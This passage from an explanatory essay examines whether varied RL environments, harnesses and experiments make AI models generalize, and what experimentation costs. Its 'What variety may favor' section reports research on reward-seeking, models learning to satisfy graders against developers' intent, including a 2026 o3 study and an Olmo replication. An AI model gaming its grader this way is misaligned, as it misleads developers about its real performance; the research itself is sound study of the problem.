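His emphasis on what comes after pretraining has some support. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. But that training included much more computation for RL as well as new tasks, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The comparison with expert systems is too harsh, because RL on programming has improved some models at mathematics, while rules for diagnosing infections were useless for anything else.

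Optimists can accept that models learn inefficiently and still expect them to take over most work. In their view, a company can find a valuable skill that its model lacks, buy or make tasks for it, add them to the next training run and repeat the process, with the model helping to build each new set of tasks. If each new skill needs fewer tasks than the last, the model may gradually learn to generalize well enough to pick up unfamiliar work from a few examples.

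Covering the economy this way may be affordable even without any generalization. The US government's standard classification lists 867 detailed occupations. If each needed its own 100,000 tasks, at $440 million per occupation, the total would be about $380 billion, which is small compared with what workers in those occupations earn in a year. This estimate leaves out physical work and jobs that nobody knows how to grade, and it assumes that there are enough competent task-writers. Still, it shows why a company might pursue this strategy even if Millidge is right about learning.

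The two sides disagree mainly about whether new skills take less work to add than earlier ones did. A developer could measure this by comparing how many tasks its model needed to learn its tenth profession and its hundredth, but developers don't publish such figures.

Some people expected better environments to make AI progress suddenly faster, because they thought developers had so far used poor ones. Greenblatt doubted this. He thought developers had already been improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, and that this partly explained how fast the trend was. Long, steady trends in AI consist of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Money moved into environments also comes out of other research that was nearly as useful.

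He expected environments to remain a major driver of progress but thought a breakthrough that would beat the trend was unlikely. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that companies had needed about two years to learn to make good chatbots after OpenAI showed how, so he expected them to start doing this kind of RL well in 2026 or 2027.

Some results from 2026, such as those on ARC-AGI-3 and Playground's robot benchmarks, look more like jumps than a steady trend. They make steady progress a less safe assumption, but they don't refute Greenblatt. His argument was mainly about software engineering, which these benchmarks don't measure, and the developers haven't said how much of the improvement came from better environments.

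### Worlds made by programs

Researchers were trying to avoid building environments by hand well before language models needed them. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a separate walker on each course. POET regularly makes altered copies of the courses, with wider gaps or higher stumps, and keeps the ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, and a walker that learned an unusual gait on one course sometimes does better on another than the walker trained there. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers to learn by training on them directly or by working through a simple sequence of increasingly hard courses.

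DeepMind applied a similar idea to games in 2021. Its program XLand generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, simple objects and other players, along with goals such as keeping a purple ball in sight of an opponent. The final agents trained on 3.4 million different tasks. They had at least some success on nearly every new task in XLand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

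In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent got several tries at each task and had a memory that lasted from one try to the next. It often had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. It learned to experiment first and then use what it had found. It adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did, and training on a larger pool of tasks made it better at adapting.

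The Adaptive Agent is good evidence for the optimists, because training on varied tasks taught it how to learn new ones. But all the tasks had the same kind of world and the same controls, and there is no evidence that the agent could have used a spreadsheet.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse different ways of adding variety to training. When a model is learning to book flights on a copied website, a developer can collect more attempts at the same bookings, ask for different bookings on the same site, or change the rules, for example by providing a site with different commands and reservations that expire after ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues use the term "environment scaling" only for changes to the rules, which include the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes and what feedback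 it gets. They think only this kind of variety teaches a model to adapt when the rules change.

They measure the difference between environments E and E′ by how differently they could appear to an agent:

d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here π is a way of acting, z is the resulting record of observations, actions and feedback, and D is the distance between two probability distributions. If d is zero, an agent could not tell the environments apart however it acted, so the second one adds no variety, even if their code is very different.

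The formula exposes this kind of false variety well, but it doesn't separate the differences that matter from those that don't. It would count a website with a new background color as different if the agent could see the color. ARC-AGI-3 used a better test, which was whether one short program could solve both of the games being compared.

There are two main ways to generate environments automatically. One is to write a program that assembles the rules. Other programs can test whether the rules are consistent and whether the grader works, and a language model can fill in realistic details, such as the text on a web page, without changing the rules. The other way is to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action. DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) uses this approach to turn a written description into a world that a player can explore. A world model can produce a much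 wider range of scenes, but it may also make mistakes that an agent could learn to exploit. For example, if a generated door unlocks whenever the player looks away, an agent could learn to look away to get through it. Someone also still has to decide what counts as success in each scene.

Zhang and colleagues consider several objections. A few carefully made environments may be more useful than thousands of generated ones. Agents may learn the quirks of artificial worlds instead of anything useful. A company whose software rarely changes may just need more tasks in one environment. They largely accept the last objection but argue that an agent meant for unfamiliar settings needs practice with changing rules. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, so the evidence has to come from other work.

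### Experiments with more variety

Sancaktar and colleagues, whose work on the order of programming problems came up earlier, also tested how much the number and variety of problems matter. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Its progress leveled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought no proportional gain.

They then had a language model write new problems. This "teacher" wrote a problem inspired by a random piece of code, and the same model, set to reason less, tried to solve it 32 times. The teacher then rewrote the problem to make it harder or easier, based on how often those attempts succeeded, for six rounds in all. After filtering, this gave about four times as many usable problems as writing each one separately. Adding 20,000 of these problems to the 25,000 real ones, with no increase in total training,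 gave better results on most programming tests than using all 81,000 real ones.

The most relevant experiment compared training in one environment with training in four. In the first environment, the model had to write a function that fits example inputs and outputs. The tasks in the other three were to find an input that produces a given output, to predict a function's output, and to find an input that makes a test fail. One model trained on 20,000 problems from the first environment, and another on 5,000 from each of the four.

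The model trained with more variety did significantly better on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. On programming, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better when it had ten attempts and only one needed to succeed. Unlike the other model, it didn't become too specialized in easy problems. A different 8-billion-parameter model trained on the four environments also did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems.

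This looks more encouraging than Xi's experiments, in which adding a second environment made almost no difference on average to scores in unseen ones. The four programming environments had much more in common with one another, and with mathematics, than shopping has with household chores. One of the researchers Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that draw on shared skills. Variety may therefore help mainly when the environments use the same underlying ability in different ways. Developers would still need to know which abilities are related.

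Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks and environments the same and varied the harness. They divided the harness into five parts: the opening instructions, the tool format, the observation format, the way it stores history, and the procedure it makes the model follow. Three versions of each part give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They chose 18 for training, so that each version of one part appeared with each version of every other part in exactly two harnesses.

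They trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 13,500 office-like computer tasks. They used two common RL methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and PPO. They tested the models on new tasks in 18 combinations that the models had never used and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The table shows the average success rate in percent.

| Model and method | No RL | RL with one harness | RL with 18 harnesses |
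|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 21.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| 4B, PPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| 30B, GRPO | 31.4 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| 30B, PPO | 31.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Variety helped in every case. On one set of professional tasks in Claude Code, GRPO with a single harness lowered the smaller model's success rate from 6.8% to 5.8%, while GRPO with 18 harnesses raised it to 14.8%. In the original harness, the larger model scored 59.6% after GRPO with the extra variety, almost the same as the 59.8% for the version trained only there.

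Which harnesses the researchers used mattered more than how many. On the main test, with the smaller model, going from one harness to three well-chosen ones raised success in the unseen combinations by 11.4 points, and going from three to 18 added 4.0 more. A random set of 18 did slightly worse than the three. Training on all 243 with the same amount of computation also did worse than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. It isn't clear why, since each version of each part came up about equally often in both cases.

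Bai and colleagues have a practical remedy for one kind of overfitting to the training regime. It would probably have helped the small model that came to rely on BabyAI's list of actions. But the models were still doing the same sort of office task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could learn a new profession. Developers also seem to still need to choose what to train on, because a good selection beat the full set on a fixed budget.

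### What variety may favor

Optimists hope that a model that has to succeed in many environments will learn general skills, because learning separate tricks for each one becomes impractical. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it too can work everywhere, because every RL environment has a grader.

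Training in a variety of environments might favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. Suppose a model starts out using each environment's trick a thousand times as often as the general strategy. Suppose ten updates double the frequency of whatever they reinforce, and the developer runs 200 updates in total. With one environment, the trick and the general strategy both double 20 times, so the trick stays a thousand times as common. With ten environments, each trick gets only 20 updates and doubles twice, while the general strategy gets all 200 and doubles 20 times. The general strategy ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick.

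The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to become dominant. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general account, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in RL that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

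The same reasoning applies to habits that developers want, such as planning ahead or checking one's work. Which strategy wins depends on how common each is at the start and how well each scores. A grader that models can fool gives reward-seeking an advantage, because it earns points that an honest attempt would miss. If every grader is sound, reward-seeking and honest effort can score equally well, and adding more environments of the same kind won't distinguish them.

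The evidence that current training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose what the grader rewarded more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find this increase. This was a course project on a single, less capable model, so reward-seeking may still appear with longer or more varied RL. But the result does mean that RL with checkable answers doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

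## The cost of iteration

The surest way to find out whether new environments or a new mixture of text will help is to train a model on them. According to premise 5, developers can find the right training material only through such trials, each of which may be expensive, slow or uninformative. A bigger budget helps much more with the expense than with the delay.

### Twenty choices and $19 billion

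Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026. That would pay for 19 training runs at $1 billion each, or 19,000 at $1 million each. Suppose the developer faces 20 yes-or-no choices about its training mix, such as whether to remove repeated web pages, add robot data or include a new set of office tasks. These choices have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Even at $1 million per run, trying them all would cost more than $1 trillion.

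A developer can avoid this search if the choices act independently, meaning that each one raises or lowers the score by the same amount whatever the others are:

score = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀

Here b is the score of the existing mix, xᵢ is 1 if the developer makes change i and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the effect of that change. There are only 21 unknown numbers, so the developer can find them with 21 runs, one with the existing mix and one for each change. With small runs, that costs $21 million.

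Luck also affects scores. Suppose that identical runs differ by about 2 points (one standard deviation) because of their random starting weights and the order of their data. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, enough to hide a change worth one point. It is better to test many changes at once. For example, 20 changes can be tested in a well-designed set of 24 runs, where each change is present in 12 runs and absent from 12, and every pair of changes is balanced in the same way. Every run helps to measure all 20 changes, and the uncertainty about each falls to about 0.8 points. Testing one change at a time would take 252 runs to reach the same precision. Bai and colleagues used this kind of design to choose their 18 harnesses.

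All these savings disappear if the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, repeating mathematical text might help when the mix contains little of it and do harm when it contains plenty. If every pair of choices can interact, there are 190 more unknown numbers, and the developer needs at least 211 runs. The developer could easily afford that many at $1 million a run, but not at $1 billion. In the worst case, a mix works only when all 20 choices are right, and getting 19 right looks no better than getting none right. The developer would then have to guess, as with a combination lock. Premise 5 is most worrying if general intelligence is like this, as it would be if it required all the features on Ngo's list together.

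### What developers spend on experiments

A billion dollars is a realistic price for the largest runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as follows:

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour / (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion on H800s, a type of Nvidia chip. This assumes a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and a utilization (the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice) of 15% to 35% in pretraining. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which would lower the cost, but RL has lower utilization, which would raise it.

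The $19 billion projection may be too low. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of OpenAI's computation went to research and training in 2025. If that share has not changed, the 2026 budget for research and training is closer to $25 billion.

Only a small part of such budgets goes to the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu estimated this part for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they went public. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives more detail for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives figures for the speech model Moshi and cites one for BLOOM, an older language model.

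| Developer or model | Measure | Share used by final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Spending | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Spending | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Computation | under 4% |
| BLOOM | Computation, part of the project | 31% |

The rest goes to finding the right data, designing networks, generating synthetic data and training models that developers never release. For Moshi, failed experiments used 10% of all the computation, and short debugging runs used almost as much as the final training.

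Olmo 3 comes closest to isolating the compute used to choose data. Experiments took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining but 97.5% in the stage where Morrison and colleagues settled the mixture of more specialized text, or 39 chip-hours of experiments for each one in the final run. The ratio is high partly because the final run at that stage was short, but it is still good evidence for premise 5. Experiments also took 91% to 93% of the chip-hours in RL. Each new stage of training adds choices to test, and in the team's earlier work, which concentrated on pretraining, experiments took only about half of the total.

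If finding out what works is the expensive part, companies that can copy the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, presumably to learn from them. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without the training of its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

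The price of a large run may also make developers cautious. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that companies with the biggest runs might keep to proven methods because a failed gamble costs them many times more. It also suggests that companies with less computation have a stronger reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation.

### Waiting for results

A developer with more money can do more runs at once, but still has to wait for one run to finish before using its result to plan the next. Three-month runs allow four rounds of learning a year, whatever the budget, while day-long runs allow hundreds.

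RL causes delays within a run too, because an attempt at a task usually can't be graded until it ends. Attempts by Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for other chips to finish generating attempts, even though the team had let the two jobs overlap.

Suppose one rollout takes 10 hours, as a substantial piece of research might, and the model needs 1,000 updates. If every update has to wait for new rollouts, the run takes 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments on mathematics, the best results came when updates could run up to eight steps ahead of the rollouts. With the same overlap, the 1,000 updates would take at least 1,250 hours, or about seven weeks. More chips of the same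 kind would produce more rollouts at once, but each rollout would still take 10 hours. Cotra's long horizons are therefore a problem of time as well as computation, since a task that takes a month to attempt allows very few updates in a year.

### How little a rollout teaches

With a pass-or-fail grader, the average information in a result, measured in bits, depends on the pass rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

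The average information in a pass-or-fail result reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a 2% pass rate it is only 0.14 bits, because a pass carries 5.6 bits but happens once in 50 attempts, and a failure carries 0.03 bits. A group of 64 rollouts therefore provides about 9 bits. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to generate 640,000 tokens to get those 9 bits.

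If each rollout gave only a pass or fail, even 100 million of them, roughly the number in Beam's RL, would provide at most 12.5 megabytes of information, about as much as a few photographs.

RL still works because pretraining has already given the model many possible approaches, and choosing among them takes only a few bits. Twenty bits are enough to pick one out of a million. Limited feedback is a much bigger problem when the model has no good approach to choose, or when it needs to learn many unrelated facts. A grader that scores several aspects of the work separately can provide more information, as long as the scores don't all rise and fall together.

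Developers also learn little from a frontier run. They can see from the test results whether the new model is better than the old one, but they have usually changed many things at once and can't afford to repeat the run 20 times to find out which changes mattered.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

The main way to reduce all these costs is the proxy experiment, a small, cheap training run that developers use to predict the result of a large one. The simplest method is to train the same small model on several datasets and choose the one that gives the best score. A more careful method is to train models of several sizes on each dataset and fit a scaling law, such as

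L(C) = A/C^α + E

Here C is the training computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α describe how quickly the loss approaches E.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose α is 0.1 for two datasets, and C is 1 for the smallest run. The first dataset has A = 1.0 and E = 2.0, and the second has A = 1.25 and E = 1.8. In the smallest run, the first dataset has a lower loss, 3.00 against 3.05. With 1,000 times as much computation, the second has a lower loss, about 2.43 against 2.50. Someone who tested only the smallest size would choose the wrong dataset for the larger run, but could predict the crossover by fitting both curves.

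Extrapolation can work over a long range. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But small runs alone can't prove that a trend will continue, so developers have to check it with the expensive larger runs they wanted to avoid.

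Small runs can also help developers choose hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the step size η. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, so a good value for a small network may ruin the training of a large one. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues introduced a remedy, maximal update parametrization (muP). It adjusts each layer's starting weights and step size to the network's width, so that an update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For example, with Adam, the usual version of gradient descent, a network 16 times as wide uses one-sixteenth the step size in its inner layers.

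Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining it. The method is less reliable for settings that prevent overfitting, because their best values also depend on the amount of data. It also doesn't help developers choose which data to use.

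### Choosing data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of whether small training runs can guide the choice of data. They prepared 25 collections of training text that differed in their sources and in how strictly they had been filtered or deduplicated. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they then checked whether the collection that gave better results with small models also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

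Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two data collections would be better for a large model about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each small model takes about 2% of the computation of a large one. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave better decisions for the same computation. The curves for different collections seemed to cross often, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

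For a single choice, 80% accuracy is very useful. If a developer made 20 choices this way and the errors were independent, it would get 16 right on average, but all 20 right only about 1% of the time. Many of the mistakes would do little harm, because small models are most likely to confuse collections that are almost equally good. The errors would be a serious problem only if success depended on getting every choice right.

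Prediction accuracy also depended on the ability tested. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a test of school science, with about a hundred-thousandth of the full computation. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, predictions were hardly better than chance until the runs were almost full size.

One cause of failure is that small models get nearly every answer wrong on a hard test, whatever they trained on. Magnusson and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts getting answers right. Using this measure on two programming tests raised the accuracy of their decisions from about chance to 80%. On two mathematics tests, it made almost no difference. Their decisions about mathematics became reliable only when they also judged the large models by probability. A developer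 who wants correct answers may not care about that measure.

The ranking of datasets can also depend on the step size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on a well-known collection of web text and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one common step size, but the version with fewer duplicates gave better results when they increased the step size slightly.

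This matters because companies often divide the work. A data team compares collections using fixed settings, and another team later tunes the settings for the chosen collection. The data team may therefore reject a collection that would have been best after tuning.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for the effect of one update on the loss on test text:

change in loss ≈ −ηs + ½η²c

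For a given dataset, s measures how well its gradient aligns with the direction that would improve the test loss, and c measures how quickly the slope changes along that step. Suppose one dataset has s = 1.0 and c = 4, and another has s = 0.9 and c = 2. At a step size of η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss slightly more. At η = 0.2, the second lowers it by 0.14 and the first by 0.12.

When the step size η is tiny, c hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with a step size at least 30 times smaller than usual. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way correlated at over 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. But a model trained with tiny steps learns very little, so the method can show which text is generally useful but not which new abilities it would produce.

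### Predictable reinforcement learning

RL has lacked equally good methods of prediction. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to develop one, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate R on problems held back from training to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. A model with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 5,000 chip-hours reaches 40% after 5,000 chip-hours.

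They combined the best existing techniques into a method called ScaleRL, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. They did the same for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, using the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict its progress up to 45,000.

Short runs could be misleading because some methods that looked best at first had lower ceilings and fell behind later. A seemingly minor change, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The order of the problems mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, which is consistent with the modest benefits of ordering in other experiments.

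These predictions extended to twice the computation used to fit the curve for the first model and about 2.8 times for Scout, far less than the thousandfold extrapolation in pretraining. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), predictions up to twice the computation were also highly reliable for mathematics, but less so for programming and planning, because progress there was noisier. The ceiling is hard to estimate because the curve usually flattens only very late in training.

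Khatri and colleagues measured progress mainly on new problems from the same collection they trained on, so their curve predicts in-domain generalization. They also found steady improvement on a separate mathematics contest, but a developer who wants to know whether mathematics training produces a better manager needs a different experiment.

### Can small runs reveal general ability?

Proxy experiments are of little use for finding what produces general cognition if small models don't have it. Magnusson's largest runs used at most 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the estimate for Astra. Models that small can't do research or learn an unfamiliar job, so nobody can use them to directly compare how well different datasets develop those abilities.

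The loss is a poor substitute because, by Gwern's estimate, mistakes such as bringing a dead character back to life hardly affect it. A dataset that taught a model to avoid them would produce almost the same loss as one that didn't, and the difference could easily be smaller than the noise between runs.

Experiments on small models can even be wrong about whether a skill will transfer. In Xi's experiments, training on BabyAI made the smaller model much better at WebShop and the larger one much worse. A developer who used the smaller model to plan the larger one's training would have made the larger model worse at WebShop while expecting it to improve. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, although a single comparison of this kind could be a fluke.

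Some improvements to algorithms also matter mainly at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better pretraining algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in frontier models, but only 1.5 a year in small ones. Someone who looked only at small models would have missed much of the benefit.

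General ability can still be detected at small scale. POET's walkers, the CoinRun agents and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent were all far smaller than today's language models, yet their developers could measure their success in unfamiliar environments. Developers can also test language models in environments left out of training. They could then look for training mixes that improve this kind of transfer as models grow from, say, 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. Such a trend would be much better evidence than a score at one size, but developers would still be betting that whatever helps a model move between simple environments also helps it with a new profession.

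### AI systems that run the experiments

AI systems now do some of this experimental work. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself (post-training is the training that follows pretraining). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a rather vague request to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it ran properly.

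Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol mainly had to adapt them. He estimated that without Sol, the work would have taken two researchers perhaps two more weeks. Saving a month of skilled work is valuable, but Sol did not discover what to train Luna on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests closer to that problem. In one, a model had five hours and a single chip to improve a small language model at a chosen task, and had to find the data and the training method itself. Sol did better than its predecessor but often fell back on a few familiar strategies, and it could not reliably design a complete training plan for different models and goals. When it reasoned for longer, it sometimes focused too narrowly on the test, which made its results worse. Sutskever thinks human developers make a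 similar mistake when they choose training environments that resemble their evaluations.

Sol also improved at finding bugs in real OpenAI experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but still solved only some of them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, seems considerably better. Early testers at the newsletter Latent Space had it choose and train models, label data, and start, monitor and stop groups of experiments, often with 20 to 50 copies working in parallel. One copy cost about $6 an hour. The testers paid around $100 for two days of work that might cost $200 to $1,000 a day from a junior engineer. These are the impressions of enthusiastic users, and they are more about engineering than about deciding what to study. An automated researcher that often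 makes mistakes like Astra's in Epoch AI's pilot experiment will waste computation very quickly.

Some evidence also suggests that AI models' judgment has improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions about AI research than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

### When labor is cheap and computation is not

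If AI systems can do the work of thousands of researchers, the number of chips available for their experiments may become the main limit on progress. How serious this limit is depends on how well research labor can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, extra labor is useless without extra computation, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. When σ is 1 and the two inputs matter equally, 100 times as much labor with the same computation gives 10 times as much research effort. When σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for almost any shortage of computation.

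In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They report that σ is close to 0 in a version of their model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. They stress that the result depends heavily on how they model AI research, and that their data are limited. In 2026 they joined Cunningham in a paper that calls the findings inconclusive.

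People who expect computation to remain the limit can point out that developers already use most of their research computation for experiments. AIs that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the computation that runs AI researchers from the computation that runs their experiments, since a company could have plenty of one and too little of the other. Thousands of AI researchers working at once will also duplicate some of one another's work.

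The other side can answer that good ideas save computation. muP replaced compute-heavy tuning of large models with a little mathematics and some small runs. With a better measure of success, Magnusson and colleagues could pick the better training data for several tests with 80% accuracy, using 0.01% of the full computation. Preventing mistakes would help less. If a project like Moshi had avoided all its failed experiments, it would have had only about 11% more computation for the successful ones.

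Much of the dispute is about which experiments need to be large. Labor can replace computation when small runs give reliable answers, but not when the effect appears only at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu's result also depends on whether experiments need to be large, since they found a strong reliance on computation when they allowed for frontier-scale experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computation or human staff. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, how much research effort increases when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. To reach the threshold, each additional point on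 the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the previous 16 points of progress on the index, that is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, though they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself but might start to soon.

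The acceleration of AI research might also stay narrow. AI researchers might rapidly improve whatever is easy to check, such as programming or training speed, while judgment and the ability to learn in new surroundings improve slowly. More automated experiments would not help much with those abilities if no experiment measured them well. But a narrow system could still find a learning algorithm that needs far less data, and developers would then have much less need to search for the right training material.
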